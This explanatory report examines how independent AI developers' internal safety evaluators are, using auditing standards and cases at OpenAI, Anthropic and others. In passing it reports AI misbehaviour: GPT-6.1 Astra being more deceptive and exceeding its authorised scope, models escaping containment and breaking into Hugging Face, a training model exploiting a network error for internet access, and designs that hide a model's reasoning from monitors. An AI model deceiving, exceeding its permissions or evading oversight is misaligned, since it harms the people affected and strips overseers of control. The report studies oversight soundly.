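# The independence of AI developers' internal safety evaluators and outside oversight of them

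## What does it mean for a safety evaluator to be independent?

AI safety evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon or to break into a computer network. Developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose models, have internal evaluation teams that test both the models and the safeguards around them. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which test results require which safeguards and who decides.

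A bad result from an AI developer's internal safety evaluators can delay a product on which their employer has spent heavily. The same employer hires and pays them, decides what they may examine, and receives their reports. Governments, customers and the public mostly see only a final statement that the model passed or that its safeguards suffice. The value of that statement depends partly on the evaluators' skill and partly on their independence, meaning their freedom to reach and report a finding without interference from those it affects. Auditors and inspectors faced this problem long before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

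### From a test result to a release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process as typical of safety frameworks. Internal teams first assess whether a model's capabilities cross a threshold linked to severe harm. If they do, the developer adds mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and tests whether they work. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

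In a hypothetical case, an evaluation team gives a new model questions about laboratory protocols because it thinks amateurs who try to make a pathogen usually fail at that step. The model scores just above the threshold.

By then, somebody has already chosen the questions, set their difficulty and decided how many days the work would get. The Forum notes that a test can be too easy to give warning or too difficult to detect risks that already exist. A manager who cuts the test back while these choices are being made never has to suppress a finding, because the test doesn't produce one.

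According to the Forum, models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and scoring methods can introduce biases that the testers did not notice. These are good reasons to doubt a test's score and run the test again. But a team may also rerun it because the head of the product wants a different result, and keep going until one score falls below the threshold. Each rerun takes time, and if the launch date doesn't move, the finding may come too late to affect the launch.

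If the score stands and the company adds safeguards, the reasoning at that stage can still be flawed. The Forum lists faults that reviewers commonly find: treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is none, keeping the supportive data and dismissing the rest, arguing in a circle from unvalidated assumptions, and relying too heavily on assumed limits to what an attacker can do. Any of these can turn "four testers did not break the filter in a week" in the team's notes into "the filter works" in the summary for executives, even if the person who writes the summary does not lie.

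The decision-maker may also receive the finding intact and still overrule it. According to the Forum, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the deployment context and the broader risk landscape, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. An executive may even be right to release the model despite an accurate warning. But if the company also controls what it publishes, nobody outside will learn about the warning.

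### The features of structural independence

An overseer is structurally independent when rules on appointment, removal, reporting, pay and access protect it from the influence of the party it oversees. This protection belongs to the post, so it does not depend on the character of the person who holds it. *Independence*, a section of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) standards for auditors of public bodies, lists the ways such protection can fail. Several match the weak points on the route above: interference with the scope of the work or the choice of procedures, unreasonable limits on time, and authority to overrule the auditors on the report's contents.

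Whoever appoints an overseer can pick someone agreeable before there is any finding to dispute. For that reason, GAO counts outside interference in appointment, assignment and promotion as a threat to independence.

Removal is the power to end the overseer's tenure, and removal protection is a rule that limits who may use that power, on what grounds and by what procedure. GAO treats any influence that puts auditors' jobs at risk as a threat to independence, unless the reason is incompetence, misconduct or the audited body's need for the audit. The last exception is wide, because a company that cannot sack its evaluators for an unwelcome report might still announce that it no longer needs an evaluation team. GAO addresses this with a separate safeguard that stops the audited body from abolishing the audit organisation.

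A unit's reporting line runs to the person or body that directs it, receives its findings and judges its work. An audit unit inside the reporting line of the area it audits faces what GAO calls a structural threat. Different people can direct a unit, receive its findings and judge its work. Internal audit, a company unit that is separate from the managers it reviews and reports to the board on whether controls work, often has two reporting lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, says in its guidance that the head of audit answers primarily to the board but may also report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. It also says the board should be able to meet the head of audit without management present.

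Investigative powers are the rights to enter premises, obtain records, question staff and run tests, and the means to enforce those rights. For an AI evaluator, the most valuable power may be access to a particular version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that a version with limited safety training can help outside assessors test underlying capabilities, since trained refusals may hide what a model can do. If an evaluator has this access only through the developer's goodwill, the developer can withdraw it when the results turn bad.

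Pay includes salary, bonuses, shares in the company and the unit's budget. GAO lists both a direct financial interest in the audited body and funding restrictions that hamper the work as threats to independence. An evaluator whose savings are in the developer's stock has a financial interest in a smooth launch, even if no manager mentions it.

Control over publication is the power to decide whether findings are released outside the organization, when, and in whose words. GAO's safeguards include provisions that keep the audited body from interfering with the findings or with the manner, means or timing of the report.

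These features depend on one another. GAO lists several ways the head of an external government audit body can qualify as structurally independent. One is direct election by voters. The others combine rules on appointment, removal and reporting. For example, a legislature may elect or appoint the head, hold the power of removal and receive the audit results. If someone else appoints the head, the legislature must confirm the choice and oversee any removal. Similarly, if a company's board appoints the head of evaluation but the chief executive is free to dismiss that person, the board's role in the appointment does little to make that person independent.

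### Structure, character and appearance

Independence does not guarantee that an evaluator is fair-minded. The professional standards for internal auditors, as reproduced by Britain's Chartered IIA, define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to do its work in an unbiased way, and objectivity as a person's unbiased mental attitude. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* instead uses objectivity as the wider term, which includes independence, impartiality, intellectual honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest.

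GAO also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind, also called independence in fact, when influences do not compromise their professional judgement. They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that their integrity or objectivity had suffered. In GAO's example, an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme for small businesses should not audit that programme. The auditor might be fair, but nobody else could be sure of that. GAO asks its own staff to attest to their independence every two weeks.

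An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, or the reverse. One who owns shares in the developer and answers to the head of the product may still report every result honestly. Another who reports directly to the board may look independent but have come to believe, after years among the people who build the models, that the launch matters more than a marginal test score. GAO calls the pressures on this second evaluator the familiarity threat and the bias threat. The wider term for the result is capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of those overseen. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a unit that reports to the board, but concedes that senior management can still capture it.

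Structure matters to outsiders mainly because they can check it. They can read a contract, a charter or a list of who has been dismissed, but they cannot observe an evaluator's state of mind. GAO judges the appearance of independence from the standpoint of a hypothetical third party with the skill and knowledge to weigh all the relevant facts, including any safeguards. Outsiders assessing an AI developer know less than this third party. Even a well-informed reader cannot apply the test if the company does not disclose who can edit a safety report or who sets the evaluators' bonuses.

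### Where evaluation teams fit in the Three Lines Model

Many companies use the Three Lines Model to decide who checks whom. The IIA (2020) developed it from an older scheme called the Three Lines of Defense. The first line delivers the company's products and services and manages the risks involved. The second line, which usually includes compliance units, provides specialist help with those risks and advises, monitors and challenges the first. Both are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and is accountable to the board. The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a refreshed version on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines*).

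At first sight, an internal evaluation team looks like second line because it has special expertise and challenges the people who build the model. If so, the 2020 text suggests that it can't be made fully independent. Second-line roles that are integral to management decisions are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A direct line to the board can give such a team some distance from management, but the team is still part of it.

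Safety testing does not fit neatly into any one line of the three lines of defense model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how AI companies could adopt the model, and his version includes testing in all three lines. The first line estimates the likelihood and severity of risks, and may use penetration testing to do so. The second provides expertise on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The third may engage its own red team to check whether the other two missed anything. Testers' independence therefore depends on whom they work for and what else they do, rather than on the testing itself.

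Evaluation teams tend to combine roles from different lines. A team whose results feed back into training, or whose members helped to build the safeguards, is doing first-line work, and when it tests those safeguards it faces what GAO calls a self-review threat. A team with the authority to block a release is making a management decision, which internal audit must not do. In 2022, Schuett also observed that technical safety teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advised companies to avoid giving them second-line duties. Developers have since built much of their release process around such teams, which makes the question of where they belong more pressing. The broader 2026 definition of the second line may not help answer it. *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, an opinion article in the trade publication GRC Report, argues that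 the new definition blurs the boundaries between lines.

Outsiders would most like evaluators to occupy the third line, and the term "internal audit" can make it seem that they already do. Schuett's later article distinguishes an audit done in-house from internal audit as a corporate function, which is organisationally separate from senior management and reports to the board. A developer's own model tests are internal audits only in the first sense. Some internal assessments could come closer to the second. The Frontier Model Forum allows that internal assessors could do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the regular ones.

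The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Two of the criticisms he reviews apply directly to evaluators: that second-line staff are often too close to the people who seek profit, and that they often lack the skill to challenge them. These are separate failures, and simple arithmetic shows how each affects the value of a safety test.

### What a pass is worth

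All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that a developer's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones, and that they wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The tests flag 80 of the dangerous models and miss 20. They flag 90 of the safe models and pass 810. That makes 830 passes, of which 20 are dangerous:

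20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%

A pass has cut the chance of danger from 10% to about a quarter of that.

Now let managers suppress half of all adverse findings, at random, and record those models as passes. Of the 80 dangerous models that the tests caught, 40 join the 20 that the tests missed. Of the 90 false alarms, 45 join the 810 safe passes:

60 ÷ (60 + 855) = 6.6%

Finally, suppose that nobody suppresses anything but the tests are poor and catch only 40% of dangerous models. They now miss 60, and the safe models fare as they did at the start:

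60 ÷ (60 + 810) = 6.9%

| Out of 1,000 models | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, every finding reported | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Good tests, half of adverse findings suppressed | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Poor tests, every finding reported | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| Poor tests, half of adverse findings suppressed | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
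| Any tests, every adverse finding suppressed | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Interference and incompetence do nearly the same damage, and a pass is informative only if the evaluators can find the danger and are free to report it. But the two problems need different remedies. Better tests don't help when a team's findings are suppressed, as the last row of the table shows, and guaranteed access to the board helps only if the team can find the problem. An outsider who knows how good the tests are but doesn't know that managers interfere will also put the chance of danger after a pass at 2.4% when it is 6.6%.

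Suppressing adverse findings at random makes passes less reliable, but the warnings that are still published remain as reliable as before. With good tests and full reporting, 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, or 47%. If half the findings are suppressed at random, 40 of the 85 models still publicly flagged are dangerous, which is also 47%. An outsider could in principle notice that warnings had become half as frequent, but a developer releases too few models for anyone to tell 17 warnings per hundred from 8 or 9. An outsider who wants to know how reliable a pass is therefore has to look at the arrangements under which the evaluators work.

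## To whom do safety teams at AI developers report?

At the leading AI developers, safety teams report to executives, who also decide whether to release the model. Directors can question that decision and sometimes reverse it, but much of what they know about it comes from the executives. OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for an outsider to follow a test result almost step by step. In September 2026, it decided not to release a model that had done badly in internal tests, providing a rare case to compare with those procedures.

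### From test result to release at OpenAI

In the first version of its safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting dangerous capabilities. The team reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The panel is still central to version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each of these risks, OpenAI sets a High and a Critical capability threshold. It promises sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development for a model that reaches Critical.

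If a new model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, that capability counts as High. Automated tests would probably detect this first, and a slower "deep dive", sometimes with human experts, can check their results. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes how the harm could still occur, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak.

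The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and may ask outside experts for an opinion. It can then recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. A panel with that instruction will tend to look for the smallest change that lets the launch go ahead. This may be good engineering, but an auditor would not normally be given such an instruction.

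The group's findings are not binding. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its opinion.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The short terms may well bring in fresh perspectives, as OpenAI says, but they also allow a chief executive to wait for the term of a member they find obstructive to end. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework.

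OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework. The group reviews proposed changes, but it only advises leadership on them, as it does on releases. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has announced a change, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

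An overruled warning is hard to hide completely from OpenAI's employees. They may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public may be unable to tell whether leadership followed it.

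### Safety under the head of research

In July 2026 OpenAI changed who manages its safety teams, after a reorganisation merged them with the research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relied on reporting by Wired, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had covered the preparedness evaluations, was leaving after the reorganisation. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese.

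Glaese already had safety experience as head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. But if Jain's staff think a model needs another month and the researchers who built it disagree, both groups now report to her. In terms of the Three Lines Model, the reorganisation put the first line, which builds the product, and the second, which challenges it, under one manager a level below the company's top executives.

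OpenAI still has not disclosed part of its organisation chart. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists the people who may propose changes to it, including a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Compliance Officer and the Head of Safety Systems. It does not give the reporting line of any of them. For the governance of deployments, it refers readers to the procedures in the *Preparedness Framework*, so the Californian and European rules did not lead OpenAI to publicly name a different decision-maker.

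### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors oversee the company's safety work through their Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Two months later, the *Preparedness Framework* described weaker powers. It says the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but it gives the power to reverse a decision to the board. The difference would matter if the committee wanted to stop a launch and the rest of the board did not.

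OpenAI strengthened the committee in October 2025 through commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The company was then turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. It agreed that the committee would belong to the Foundation's board and could require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he could attend as an observer. The company's directors also had to set aside shareholders' financial interests when dealing with safety and security.

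On paper, a group of directors can stop the chief executive, Sam Altman, from releasing a model. Although the Foundation and the company have separate boards, the separation is limited, because most of the Foundation's directors at the time of the conversion, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

The committee's access to information may be a bigger weakness. The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendations to leadership, and leadership must provide any report the committee wants. The published procedures do not give the group, or the staff who ran the tests, a right to take an overruled warning directly to the directors. The committee can demand any finding it knows about, but it learns of findings mainly from the executives whose decisions it reviews. Internal auditors deal with this problem by meeting the board without management present. OpenAI's directors may hold such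 meetings with its safety staff, but its framework does not require them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives the committee a role in changing the rules. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the committee "for oversight", which is less than a right to approve them. They also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's duties under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see that a rule has changed but not whether the committee objected.

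The process had changed again by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees begin using a model that had been limited to research, and another before its release to outsiders. Internal use receives more attention than under the 2025 framework, which concentrated on deployment and on the most dangerous models in development. The Safety Advisory Group's role is less definite. In 2025 it had to review every deployment within the framework's scope, while the November post says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. Perhaps OpenAI chose the looser wording because the new process covers many small internal decisions, but it does not specify who decides which cases the group sees.

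### Anthropic's officer and its trust

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure that the company carries out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer also received staff reports of breaches of the policy and had to notify the board promptly of any that posed a material risk of catastrophe.

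Version 2 also required the two of them to send the board their decision, the underlying report and the feedback on it before they went ahead. Anthropic's directors therefore received test results without requesting them, whereas OpenAI's committee may have to ask. But the two people who sent the results were still managers. When Anthropic introduced version 2, it gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was unusually well placed to understand test results, but few people had a larger stake in the models that the tests might hold back.

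The same reports went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect some of the directors who supervise the company's executives, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority. The trustees cannot veto a release. If they thought the company was ignoring its evaluators, their remedy would be to elect different directors, which would be far too slow to affect a launch the following week. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large that supermajority had to be when it described the Trust in 2023.

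Version 3 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic rebuilt it around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for reducing them. It also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the evaluators' position even though they still report to the same people. An executive who wanted to go ahead despite a bad result previously had to break or rewrite a written pledge, but can now argue that a competitor is too close for the company to pause.

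Anthropic has also had one internal team review another's reasoning. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work, together with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. A separate team is less likely to share the authors' blind spots, and publishing the review makes it harder for a manager to soften the criticism later, but both groups still work for the same executives.

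### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind relies on committees of managers. It said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that when a model reached a warning threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response. Senior executives ran both councils in 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. The framework did not say how the councils vote or when a finding goes to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

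Google DeepMind reviews safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the company previously reviewed them for external launches. Under version 3 of the framework, it also reviews them before large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced machine-learning research. Version 3 also introduced explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Google says it will share information with government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google itself decides whether a risk meets this description.

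The other three developers had published less about their decision-makers by 2025. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta left the final judgement to "senior-level decision-makers" without naming their posts. xAI's risk management framework assigned particular dangers to "risk owners" within the company. Microsoft specified that the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decided whether to go ahead. The process was subject to internal audit and board oversight. Of the three, only Microsoft mentioned a third-line check on the people who make the decision, but it did not say how often the auditors look at model evaluations.

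### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for doing complex tasks with little human supervision, in October 2026. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference was due to begin, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

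The reason was the model's results in the company's own tests. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's report, the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what it had done, and was more deceptive than the earlier model. OpenAI did not identify the two evaluations in that account, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the scores were or whether the company had set a pass mark beforehand.

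It is also unclear who made the decision. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, attributes it to OpenAI as a company and quotes Jain on the "extremely high bar" for models released to users. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision was Altman's or his designee's to make, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain may have recommended the decision, made it as a delegate, or only explained it to the press. Neither The Free Press Journal nor Israel National News mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

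Which of these happened matters for the evaluators' independence. If the directors forced the company to stop, the committee's power works in practice. If Altman accepted his staff's advice, the episode shows that he was willing to listen this time, but the next chief executive may not be.

OpenAI also gave up less than it might appear by refusing to release the model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson told CNBC that more were coming soon. The company still had new models to sell without the upgrade. It was also under heavy scrutiny. In July two of its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other incidents had followed. A further incident, involving a model that OpenAI knew to be deceptive, would have been very damaging.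 Executives who cared only about revenue might have made the same choice. By November OpenAI was listing GPT-6.1 Astra among models that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so it may still release the model.

In August 2026, internal evaluations indicated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it paused internal work on Astra on August 7. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 it had still not done so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and the work was waiting for a move to stricter security controls. The evaluation result did stop the work, but management still had to settle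 the standard for restarting it while a valuable model was on hold.

### The case for management control

An executive who runs both research and safety can stop work quickly. After the Hugging Face incident, Glaese said that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met OpenAI's new requirements, however long that took. The remark, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, would mean much less from the head of an advisory unit with no authority over researchers. On September 20, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order,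 which is faster than any board committee could convene.

Managers also know more about the models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation on these grounds. He argued that safety work should be part of model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (quoted from Wired in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Testers who join a project early can ask for changes before they become hard to make. They also hear about problems that researchers might not put in a report to an outside unit.

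The final argument is that if one person makes the decision, directors and courts know whom to hold responsible when it goes wrong. A panel, a committee and a trust that all have a veto may each assume that another has looked at the evidence.

However, the same executives are also responsible for revenue. In his memo to staff, Chen justified closer coordination by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. But shorter cycles also leave less time for tests and make every extra week of testing more expensive for the business. An executive who feels that pressure has a reason to see a marginal result as noise, and may sincerely believe that it is.

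The argument from speed supports letting managers stop a model, but it is a much weaker case for letting them release one on their own, because a launch can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. The argument from knowledge does not require researchers' managers to set the evaluators' bonuses or receive their findings first. A developer could keep its evaluators next to the researchers and have them also report to the directors. As for responsibility, a single decision-maker is accountable only to people who can find out what the evidence was at the time.

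In September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines for training its most advanced models. The suggested practices include dissents, approvals, audits and escalations, according to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026). The dissents take the form of pre-mortems, exercises in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. How much this protects a dissenter depends on where an escalation ends. If it ends with the vice-president of research and safety, the concern reaches no one above the manager in charge of both functions.

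Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, goes further than proposing a second reporting line. He gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. On this view, better internal reporting lines would improve the information behind the decision but would still leave the decision to the company. Companies might reply that nobody else yet knows the models well enough to decide, though that is partly because the companies disclose so little.

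The table compares what the developers have published about the people who review their tests. The entries for Anthropic's officer are based on version 2 of its policy, and those for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are based on their 2025 frameworks. "Not stated" means that these documents do not give a clear answer.

| Developer | Appointment | Protection from removal | Reporting line | Investigative powers |
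|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group | One-year terms; no stated limit on earlier removal | Safety teams report to the vice-president of research and safety; the group advises leadership; a Foundation committee oversees both | The group can request more tests; the committee can require reports from leadership and halt a release |
| Anthropic | Not stated for the Responsible Scaling Officer; the Trust elects some directors | Not stated | The officer decides with the chief executive; reports go to the board and the Trust | The officer receives staff reports of breaches; other powers not stated |
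| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Councils led by executives | The councils review responses to warning thresholds; other powers not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Not stated |
| xAI | The company designates risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated | Executive officers for AI governance, with board oversight | Internal audit can review the process |

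## What protects a safety evaluator from dismissal?

Most employees of American AI developers work at will, so their employer may dismiss them at any time for any lawful reason. Safety staff have no general exemption, and the developers' published frameworks do not specify who may dismiss an evaluator or on what grounds. Their protection therefore comes mainly from laws against retaliation. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the dispute that followed shows how hard it is to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

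### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, on "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes down as it solves a problem. People can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the paper argued that developers should preserve that ability.

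Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI company staff were discussing designs for AI models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

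Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt campaigned against designs that OpenAI might want to use, but he was also part of the outside team that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with.

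On September 1 the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in three safety researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, on October 1 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

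Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had lost its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

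Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, an account that does not involve METR. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and immediately reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

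On October 8 the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. They addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly to the wider safety field. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI).

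In a public reply on October 9, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

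### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers after a leak inquiry, that Korbak's work included contact with METR, and that he used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. Both also say they support the letter's recommendations. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and OpenAI does not contest this in its public reply.

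They disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI acted. All three deny sharing secrets with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI says the use of Signal was only one of its reasons. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

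OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the policy or the dates. It is also unknown who made the final decision or whether any director examined the evidence first. News coverage up to the end of November 2026 mentions no lawsuit, independent review or official finding.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the access narrower than Sam Altman had promised. The agreements are weak evidence of the reason for the dismissals, since a company can punish individuals for their outside contacts and still want the partnership.

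### Why outsiders cannot judge the case

OpenAI investigated the researchers, decided the case and controls nearly all the evidence an outsider would need to test its explanation. An outsider would start with the policy as it stood before the alleged breach, then find out how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. It would also help to know whether any of the other people security staff interviewed in the inquiry had done similar things and kept their jobs. Internal messages might show whether a manager wanted the three researchers gone before the inquiry began.

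The timing fits either explanation. Investigators looking for the source of a leak behind an article about hidden reasoning would naturally look at the people who had spent the summer arguing about it. But a manager tired of those arguments would also have found the inquiry convenient.

OpenAI's statement does not help much either, because an honest employer and a retaliating one could both have written it. Companies often have sound reasons to keep personnel matters private, such as protecting the privacy of the people dismissed. They may also have learned that being specific is risky. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, quoted in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the company told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had taken to the board. That explanation gave critics much more to attack than a vague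 one would have.

The researchers cannot settle the matter on their own. They know what they sent, but it is hard to prove that nobody leaked anything, and they cannot use any messages that have disappeared to clear themselves. They also have reputations to defend.

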